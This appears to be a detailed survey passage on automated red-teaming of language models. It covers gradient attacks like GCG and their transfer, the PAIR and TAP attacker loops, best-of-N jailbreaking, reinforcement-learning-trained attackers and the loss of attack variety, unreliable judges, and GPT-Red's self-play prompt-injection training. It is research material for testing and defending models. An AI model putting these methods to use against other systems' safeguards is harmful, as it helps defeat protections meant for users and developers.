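The token-forcing loss is only a proxy for the tester's requirement. The two match closely for "blue teapot", although the loss rewards the phrase only at the start of the output, while the test counts it anywhere. They match less closely for broader requirements. When the failure is compliance with a harmful request, searches usually force only an opening phrase in which the model agrees, and rely on the model to continue in the same way. But the model can produce the opening and then refuse or say nothing useful. It can also comply in words that the loss did not reward.

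Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured GCG's success in two ways. A simple check counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, while a stricter one used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply was harmful. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% under the simple check and 62.6% under the stricter one. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. The stricter check therefore lowered the success rate by about a third on the first model and two fifths on the second.

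Better optimization can widen this gap. In the same study, a modified search sometimes accepts a candidate with a slightly higher loss to escape local minima. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate measured by the simple check to 73.6%, while the rate measured by the judge stayed within its margin of error.

On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of the attempts successful. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models also come from different developers and were trained differently. The searches were also short, with 200 steps of 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the original budget. These small searches rarely worked on this model, but that is weaker evidence about how a full-budget search would perform.

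A better optimizer sometimes does produce more real failures. *Claudini* applied its best methods to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The goal was to make the model print one fixed word in place of its answer. Printing that target string was itself the failure, so the loss described the failure exactly. The agent-designed v82 succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline, so the progress made on random targets carried over to this attack.

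### Transfer between models

GCG needs the model's weights, but a string optimized on one model sometimes works on another. To make this more likely, Zou and colleagues optimized one string for 25 requests and several open models at once, adding up the gradients and losses. They then tested commercial models of the time on 388 new requests. A string optimized on four open models succeeded on 47.4% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2.

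When Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked, the success rates rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. They suggest that the strings worked well on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Optimizing the string for too long made it transfer less well. In the first half of a 500-step run, the loss on the open models fell and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss kept falling slowly but success on the commercial models declined, which suggests the string was overfitting to the open models. A tester who wants a string for an unseen model therefore has a reason to stop early, but can't tell from the loss alone when to stop.

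In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested transfer among five open models of about seven billion parameters each. They optimized strings at the end of 100 harmful prompts, then tried each string at both the end and the beginning. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the string worked in at least one position, as judged by GPT-4. The diagonal shows results on the model used for the search.

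| Optimized on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 52 |
| Mistral | 13 | 1 | 94 | 0 | 63 |
| Llama 2 | 25 | 5 | 59 | 41 | 73 |
| Vicuna | 12 | 1 | 44 | 0 | 97 |

Whether a string transferred depended more on the model it was tried on than on the model it was optimized on. Strings from every source model worked on Vicuna for at least half of the prompts, but none of the strings optimized on the other four models worked on Llama 2. Success on an easily attacked model is therefore weak evidence that a string will work on others.

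The high figures for Vicuna also depend on trying the strings in a second position. Strings optimized on Qwen2.5 worked on Vicuna for only 15% of prompts in their original place, and trying them at the beginning added 37 percentage points. The comparison includes no random strings as a control, so some of these successes may have little to do with the optimization.

In the DeepSeek column, strings optimized on DeepSeek itself worked for 12% of prompts, while strings from Qwen2.5 worked for 27% and those from Llama 2 for 25%. Oddly, direct access to the model's gradients worked less well than borrowing strings from another model. Either the search often got stuck on DeepSeek, or it lowered the loss without producing the failures the judge was meant to detect.

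## Attacker models that revise their own prompts

An attacker model needs only the target's replies to write candidate inputs, so it works even at the most restricted level of access. In the simplest version, the attacker's weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the target is in its context, the text it reads before writing the next prompt.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker starts with instructions that describe the output it should obtain and give examples of persuasive approaches. It then repeats four steps:

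1. The attacker writes a short assessment of how to improve on its earlier attempts, followed by a new prompt.
2. The target answers this prompt without seeing the earlier ones.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the answer is not a failure, the search adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's context.

In the "blue teapot" test, a direct request might produce a refusal, which the judge scores 1 out of 10. The attacker might then prompt the target for a kitchen inventory and get a list that includes a blue kettle and a white teapot. The judge scores this near miss a 5. The response shows that the target will mention teapots and colors even when the prompt doesn't request the phrase, so the attacker's next prompt can be about a kitchen where everything is blue.

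PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, so its limit is 90 queries. A successful search takes roughly the twenty queries mentioned in the paper's title. The table shows results for 100 harmful requests, with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker. The last column also counts failed searches, assuming that each used all 90 queries.

| Target model | Attack success rate | Queries per successful search | All queries per success |
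|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 56% of the same requests, with about 256,000 evaluations each. PAIR needed far fewer evaluations on targets it could break, but its average covers only successful searches, so it leaves out the evaluations a tester would use on unsuccessful ones.

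### What takes the place of the gradient

Unlike GCG, which relies on the gradient, PAIR's attacker uses its language ability to rewrite a request so that it keeps its meaning but comes across differently. It also uses the target's reply to guide the revision, since a refusal based on the request's purpose calls for a different change than a reply based on a misreading of the request.

Much of PAIR's success seems to come from the information the attacker has at the start. Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely on the first or second attempt of a conversation. Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%. The smaller drop may be due to chance, because the complete method scored 93% in this test and 88% in the main one, apparently with the same settings.

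The judge's score may help the attacker revise its prompts less than one would expect. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two small attackers and several judges. With a better judge, the top-ranked prompt was more likely to work, but the share of requests for which at least one of 25 prompts worked hardly changed. For these attackers, the score helped pick out the best prompt afterwards but did little to improve the prompts.

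### Branching and pruning in TAP

A PAIR conversation can keep pursuing a poor idea until it runs out of attempts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores several revisions at once. In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards revisions that no longer make the original request, and TAP sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The search runs for up to ten rounds. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, TAP does not count how often it has tried each branch.

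The table compares the methods on 50 harmful requests, with the average number of queries in parentheses. These averages include failed searches.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

On the GPT models, TAP found more failures than PAIR with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's advantage came largely from searching longer. PAIR apparently stopped at 60 queries, since it used that many on Llama 2, where it found no failures, while TAP's settings allow up to 340. Per failure found on Claude 3 Opus, TAP used about 194 queries and PAIR about 229. These counts exclude calls to the attacker and the evaluator, including those for prompts that TAP discarded before sending.

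Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately on GPT-4 Turbo. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can crowd useful ones out of the ten places.

Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even with 40 runs of the search per request. This drop probably overstates the value of branching. The search averaged only 33.1 queries per request. If that average covers all 40 runs, even the failed requests averaged fewer than two queries per run. The off-topic check probably ended most runs early, since a search without branches must stop when it discards its only prompt.

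*StruQ* (2024) adapted TAP to make a model print a harmless target text, and replaced TAP's judge with a search for that text in the output. If such a check returns only pass or fail, all prompts tie until one succeeds, so the ten prompts TAP keeps are arbitrary.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B and cite the PAIR paper, but the latest version of that paper gives 2%. The two figures come from different sets of requests and different judges.

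### Language models as the mutation step

Genetic search, used above on sequences of driving actions, also works on a population of prompts. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes a version that swaps sentences and paragraphs between prompts, then has a language model rephrase the results as the mutation step. Rephrasing keeps the text readable, which random token changes usually would not.

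The mutating model needs no access to the target, but scoring the prompts may require access to the target's internals. AutoDAN, for example, is a white-box method. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes it as a hierarchical genetic algorithm that starts from human-written prompts. Other methods use only the target's output.

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is close to a genetic search with a very small population. It gave a fixed attacker model a few example prompts and asked for another. When the new prompt caused an unsafe output and scored higher than the lowest-scoring example, it replaced that example. The searches targeted versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and ran for 1,000 iterations each.

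This selection rule made the attacker repeat itself. On one version of the target, 90.8% of its prompts succeeded, but only 30.8% were unique. A simpler rule, which always replaced the most recently added example, succeeded with 49.8% of prompts, and 96.8% were unique. If "unique" counts distinct prompts, the first rule found fewer distinct failures despite its higher success rate: at most 308 different successful prompts, compared with at least 466 for the second. Mehrabi and colleagues increased variety by adding a diversity term to the score, but this lowered the success rate somewhat.

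A population can still improve considerably. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a swarm of attackers raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 33.3% in the first two of 15 generations to 73.3% in the last. Each generation had only about 15 of the 225 attacks, so the 73.3% figure is imprecise.

### Independent draws with best-of-N sampling

A tester can check whether revision helps by comparing it with the same number of attempts that ignore earlier results. Best-of-N sampling makes N independent attempts and succeeds if any of them works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalization of each request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method succeeded for 41% of 159 harmful requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

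Making random changes to the request over 500 attempts raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 22, depending on the model, compared with sending the original request 500 times. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

They found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

and could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at the full budget with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

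Under random sampling, a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt would follow a faster, exponential curve. The slower growth comes from averaging over requests that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a third of requests have a p of 1 in 10, a third 1 in 1,000, and a third 1 in 100,000. After 100 attempts per request, the search has succeeded on almost all of the first group and about 10% of the second, for an overall success rate of 37%. After 10,000, it has succeeded on almost all of the first two groups and about 10% of the third, for a rate of 70%. Each new group takes a hundred times as many attempts because the search doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones.

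*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) compares this pattern with a similar one for mathematical problems that a model attempts repeatedly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve for attacks is a clean power law, and attributes a faster rise at very large N to the limited number of requests in the datasets. In the example, the rise would speed up in the same way after 100,000 attempts, because no harder group is left. A forecast far beyond the tested budget therefore depends on requests for which the search has not yet found a successful attack.

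### Sequential revision at an equal number of queries

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) directly compares revision with independent attempts. The paper describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but this test used a fixed attacker, an internal model without the usual training to refuse. The attacker had to write a message that made a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its system or developer. It either wrote N independent attacks or made N queries in sequence, where it could read the results of each before writing the next.

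Sequential revision succeeded on more test cases with the same number of queries to the target, and its lead widened as the query budget grew. The widening lead is the more informative result, because it would probably not have kept growing if the attacker had only been better at choosing its first few prompts.

Here too, attackers that make the same number of queries may use different amounts of computation, since a sequential attacker must read a longer record before each new query. The tool that Wallace and colleagues describe can also return token log-likelihoods and feedback from judge models along with the finished reply, so an attacker that sees only text might gain less.

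The PAIR paper had reported the opposite pattern. Gains diminished as a conversation grew longer, and success fell in conversations of more than 50 attempts because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. The paper therefore recommended many short conversations. The results probably differ mainly because the attackers do. PAIR's attacker, Mixtral, could make little use of a long record of failures, whereas OpenAI's much newer model could keep learning from one. It could also edit its attacks in files and write programs to generate them.

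### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

PAIR and TAP still break some recent models, but their success rates vary widely. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with only ten queries for each of 100 harmful requests, along with its own method, JSB, which uses a more detailed judge.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 78% |
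| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 19% |

JSB's judge checks whether a reply engages with the request and rates its relevance, specificity and completeness. If the score improves, the attacker works on the weaker of specificity and completeness. If it doesn't, the attacker switches to an approach it hasn't tried, and once it has tried them all, it restarts from the best attempt so far. These rules address the problem of repeating one idea. With 40 queries, JSB reached 31% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and TAP reached 25%.

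With its original settings, TAP would use up ten queries in two rounds, sending four prompts in the first and six in the second, so its large lead over PAIR can't come from deep search.

These three targets are small, inexpensive models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested larger ones on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP could send at most 24 prompts per request. The one-shot method rewrites the request once in persuasive language, without feedback.

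| Target model | TAP | One-shot persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% |

PAIR succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.7% of a smaller set of requests. About half of TAP's successes against each Fable model came in the first of three rounds.

Feedback helped much more against some targets than others. TAP succeeded about 12 times as often as one-shot persuasion on Fable 5, but barely more often on Fable 5.1. *LJ-Bench* (2026) found a one-shot persuasion method nearly as effective as PAIR on Gemini models. TAP also made more attempts than one-shot persuasion, so its lead on Fable 5 reflects both feedback and the extra attempts. Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference between the two Fable models.

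*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for TAP on the open-weight model Llama Scout, with an average of 25.4 trials per goal.

### Judges that a reply can fool

A search stops when the judge reports a failure, so a false alarm inflates the success rate and ends a search that might have found a real failure later. Hughes and colleagues checked every reported success by hand. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the corrected success rates leveled off at large numbers of attempts because false alarms had stopped some searches early.

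In PAIR searches on Opus 4.8, Franco's panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes reported by the scorer used during the search. The success rate was 7.7% after the panel's review, but would have been about 49% based on the scorer alone. Panel members also disagreed with each other. The strictest confirmed 20.0% of all the reported successes it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 40% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 counted as technical successes, but none produced usable harmful content, often because the

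 model had reinterpreted the request as a harmless one. On GPT-4o, 60.9% of attacks counted as technical successes and 45.8% produced usable harmful content.

A stricter judge misses more failures. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 100 replies. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable replies and missed 7% of the failures. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, wrongly flagged 7% but missed 47%. They considered false alarms the worse error and chose Llama Guard, so PAIR's success rates in their main results may be too low.

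The reported success rate also depends on the score threshold. PAIR normally requires a score of 10 out of 10, but no attempt in the experiments for *DoubtProbe* (2026) reached it, which would have meant a success rate of zero. After reading sample replies, the researchers counted a 9 as a success.

### Attackers that refuse or fall behind

An attacker model may decline to help. Chao and colleagues tested three attackers against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 69%, the much smaller Vicuna 78%, and Mixtral 88%. They suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training lowered its success rate, although it may also have had more trouble with the required output format.

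Testers usually choose attacker models that rarely refuse. Franco used open-weight models with their refusals removed, and Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open models to reduce refusals. But the most capable models are often closed, so outside testers may have to attack a strong model with a weaker one. A developer can avoid this problem by using an internal attacker model, as OpenAI did.

Panfilov and colleagues measured the effect of this gap with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, as a measure of capability. For a score p between 0 and 1, let logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The capability gap is

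δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and their median curve over the targets is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 0.62, about the level of the strongest in the study, would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against an equally capable target, and 5% against one that scores 0.85. These rates are for the best of four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts each.

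The curve describes a correlation. More capable targets are often newer and may have had better safety training, which would lower the success rate regardless of the attacker's ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their test scores, so safety training can affect resistance independently of capability.

The evidence on the attacker's side is more direct, because a tester can change the attacker and keep the target. Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the older Vicuna-13B in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, again with ten queries. TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%, but JSB's fell only from 86% to 78%. JSB's preset approaches and detailed feedback may make it less dependent on the attacker's ability.

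A general test score can also miss skills that matter for attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with the science and engineering parts. They note that their curve might not hold for a model trained specifically to attack other models, since training could make it a much better attacker than its test score suggests.

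## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP keep information about a target in the attacker's context, so each new search starts without it. Reinforcement learning stores that information in the attacker's weights instead. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, a judge scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring prompts more probable. After enough rounds, the attacker may succeed with its first prompt where an untrained attacker would have needed many. The gradient passes only through the attacker, so the method needs nothing from the target except its replies.

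### The training objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, state the usual objective. The attacker π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and R(y) scores the reply. Training looks for the attacker that maximizes

E[R(y) − β · D(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z))].

Here π_ref is a reference language model, usually the attacker before training. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(x|z) − log π_ref(x|z) over the attacker's own prompts. It grows as the attacker's prompts become less like normal language. Without this penalty, the attacker could learn to write gibberish that gets a high score.

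The penalty combines two incentives. The log π_ref term favors prompts that an ordinary language model would write, much as the likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing favors ordinary disturbances. The log π term favors randomness. For a given instruction, the best possible attacker under this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where R(x) is the average score of the target's replies to x. The ideal attacker therefore spreads its attempts over many prompts, but a small β can make it concentrate on very few. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and score 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the ideal attacker writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second. With β = 0.01, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often.

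### One group-relative update

Several recent studies train attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each prompt's score with the group's average. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, give the advantage of prompt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

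Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for the "blue teapot" test, and the judge scores the replies from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.41.

| Target's reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.86 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.86 |
| Mentions a blue kettle and a white teapot | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| Prints "blue teapot" | 1 | +1.59 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the last two prompts and lowers the probability of every token in the first two, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the attacker, usually to 20% of each token's probability. If a token in the fourth prompt had a probability of 0.10, the objective rewards raising it to 0.12 but no further. The same update includes the KL penalty.

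If the target refuses all four prompts, or all four succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no training signal for the attacker, although the tester has run four evaluations.

With pass-or-fail scores, groups without a signal are common on robust targets. If each prompt has a 1% chance of success, 85% of groups of 16 contain no successes, and at a 0.1% chance, 98% contain none. When a group has a single success, that prompt gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. A few lucky prompts can therefore have a large influence on the attacker early in training.

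Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They used GPT-4.1 to give graded scores to the target's replies and separate scores to the attacker's prompts, so a failed attack could still receive some reward. They also trained the attacker against a fixed target before training a defender alongside it. When both started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

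The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, training raised its success rate on HarmBench requests from 60% to 91%. With a single prompt per request, the rate rose from 33% to 79.5%. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed reached only 55% and 25.5% on the same two tests, no better than the original model, so refusals were evidently not what limited it. Refusals did limit a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 0.5% because it tended to recognize the task and hold back. Training overcame this within about ten steps, and the model eventually reached 71%.

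### The first trained attackers and mode collapse

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced the method. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was another copy of Gopher. The attacker wrote questions to open a conversation, and a classifier estimated whether the chatbot's reply was offensive.

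"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" began with half a million questions from an untrained attacker model, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. It fine-tuned the attacker on those successful questions so that reinforcement learning would start with some successes. With the weakest KL penalty tested, the trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time.

The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the trained attacker's questions, because it had settled on asking what someone would do if they were invisible. This narrowing to a few kinds of attack is called mode collapse. A somewhat stronger penalty prevented the most severe collapse, and the resulting questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. A tester who wanted only one offensive reply would not have needed to train the attacker, since the untrained version found one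 in about 27 questions. Training is more useful for finding many different failures, which mode collapse makes harder.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues point out that the usual objective doesn't reward new prompts more than repeated ones. They added two novelty rewards that compare each prompt with all the attacker's earlier ones. The first falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts, and the second falls as its sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, gets closer to theirs. A successful prompt therefore receives a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly.

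The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. On a task where the target continued a movie review, the novelty rewards made the prompts much more varied without reducing the share of toxic replies. On two targets that follow instructions, they increased both the variety of prompts and the share of toxic replies. Of the simpler remedies, a stronger KL penalty increased variety but made the attacks less effective, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, fell well short of the novelty rewards. These comparisons count every prompt written during training, which suits a search because failures found along the way are as useful as those found at the end.

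The result on a more robust target is less convincing. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one published example, the model replies that college football is not a real activity, and in another that a child cannot do anything for a parent. These replies are wrong and odd but hardly toxic, yet the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities of 51% and 85%. The attacker seems to have found errors in the classifier as well as failures in the target.

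### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed the training goal by using a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward is the product of two terms. One increases with the judge's probability that the target's reply is toxic, and the other increases with the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model.

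The loss for a prompt x is

(log [Z · π(x) / R(x)])²,

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts. Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, so that Z should be 10. The loss is zero when the attacker writes them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the attacker writes the best prompt 90% of the time, the loss is positive, and training makes that prompt less frequent. Training that only maximized the expected reward would have pushed it toward 100%.

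In principle, with suitable settings, the GFlowNet reward describes the same distribution as the ideal attacker under the usual objective with a KL penalty. In practice, the methods differ partly in how they train. A GFlowNet can learn from prompts that the current attacker would rarely write, including stored prompts and those sampled at high temperature, so it is less likely to forget a kind of attack it has stopped using.

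Lee and colleagues then added a second stage. They kept the first-stage prompts that were both effective and fluent, and fine-tuned the original language model to imitate them all equally. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a toxic reply, for attackers trained against Gemma-2B and tested on other models. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The last row shows results for an untrained model prompted with five example attacks.

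| Attacker | Gemma-2B (training target) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Novelty rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Untrained, with examples | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 25.5 |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on its training target because it had collapsed to generating nearly identical prompts. These prompts also worked on Mistral-7B, but on none of the nine other models in the full comparison. REINFORCE would have looked like the best method if it had been tested only on its training target.

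The first GFlowNet stage did worse than the untrained attacker on most models, so the final result depended heavily on the second stage, which needs good prompts to learn from. On Llama-2-7B, the first stage collected 9,021 usable prompts, while the novelty-reward method collected none. The novelty-reward method's failure also casts some doubt on the 196 prompts that Hong and colleagues found on the same target, since Lee and colleagues used a different judge, Llama Guard. Other settings differed too.

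### Where the variety disappears

Novelty rewards and GFlowNets address mode collapse without showing where in the training loop it begins. Tava (2026) investigated this experimentally in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was the small model Phi-4-mini. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure, and GRPO updated the attacker using only those marks as the reward.

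Tava ran this loop in three versions. In the co-trained version, the defender also trained on successful attacks after every second iteration. In the second, the defender stayed frozen. The third was the co-trained version with the attacker's learning rate halved. To measure variety, Tava took the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's value. Success means the share of attacks that worked on the original defender. Before training, this share was 4%.

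| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Variety retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Training against an adapting defender delayed the attacker's loss of variety but did not prevent it. A lower learning rate also appears to help, but mostly because the attacker had learned less. When Tava compared the versions at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the attacker with the lower learning rate had kept 75% of its variety, and the one trained against an adapting defender had kept 93%.

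In the records of each iteration, the narrowing appears to start with the reward. From the first iteration on, distances between successful attacks were 7% to 30% smaller than distances across the full set of attacks. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success for the same request were also 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to work, whether or not the defender had just changed. An algorithm that reinforces successes will therefore keep moving toward attacks that are already more alike. In the last four iterations, one four-word opening began more than 80% of the attacks in the co-trained version and at least 80% in the frozen one.

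Tava's KL penalty was probably too weak to counteract this. Its weight was 0.005, so its correction to a token that had become too common could never exceed 0.005. By comparison, a successful attack has an advantage of at least 0.26 in a group of 16 with at least one failed attack.

Tava largely ruled out some other explanations for the decline in variety. The attacker trained on at most 512 attacks per iteration, but these were as varied as the attacks it didn't train on. A few updates were extremely large, but the version with the lower learning rate narrowed even though it had no such updates early on. Attacks grew longer, which accounts for part of the measured decline. After a correction for length, the co-trained attacker retained 0.68 of its variety at the end.

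The evidence has two main weaknesses. First, Tava ran each version only once, and chance differences between runs were large. The co-trained and frozen versions were identical until the first defender update, yet their variety scores already differed by 0.16 at that point. Second, Tava didn't change the reward, so the experiment can't show that a different reward would have preserved variety.

Randomness in word choice is a poor substitute for such a reward because an attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep an attacker's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. In Tava's runs, too, attacks for the same request continued to share few three-word sequences while their embeddings moved closer together.

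### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained mainly on prompt injection, approaches the problem from the defender's side. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete a directory.
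2. The attacker writes text for one permitted place in the task, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach. These earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the submitted text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task. Both then update.

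If the defender is frozen, the attacker can exploit the same weaknesses throughout training. In self-play, the defender learns to resist a successful attack, so the attacker's reward falls until the attacker finds another. Wallace and colleagues observed this cycle as repeated dips in the attacker's success rate. Elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning, appeared only later in training.

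Self-play against a single defender still often led to mode collapse, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single pattern works on all of them, and the attacker gains by probing each for its particular weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. However, the evidence that the finished model's attacks are varied comes from reading them. Wallace and colleagues give no measurement of variety during training like Tava's, so it is unclear how much variety GPT-Red lost.

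Tava's results do not contradict those of Wallace and colleagues. Tava's defender was a single small model trained for only about 12 optimizer steps per update, and even this delayed the narrowing. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

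In one test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents. GPT-Red had not seen these scenarios in training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to GPT-5.1. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

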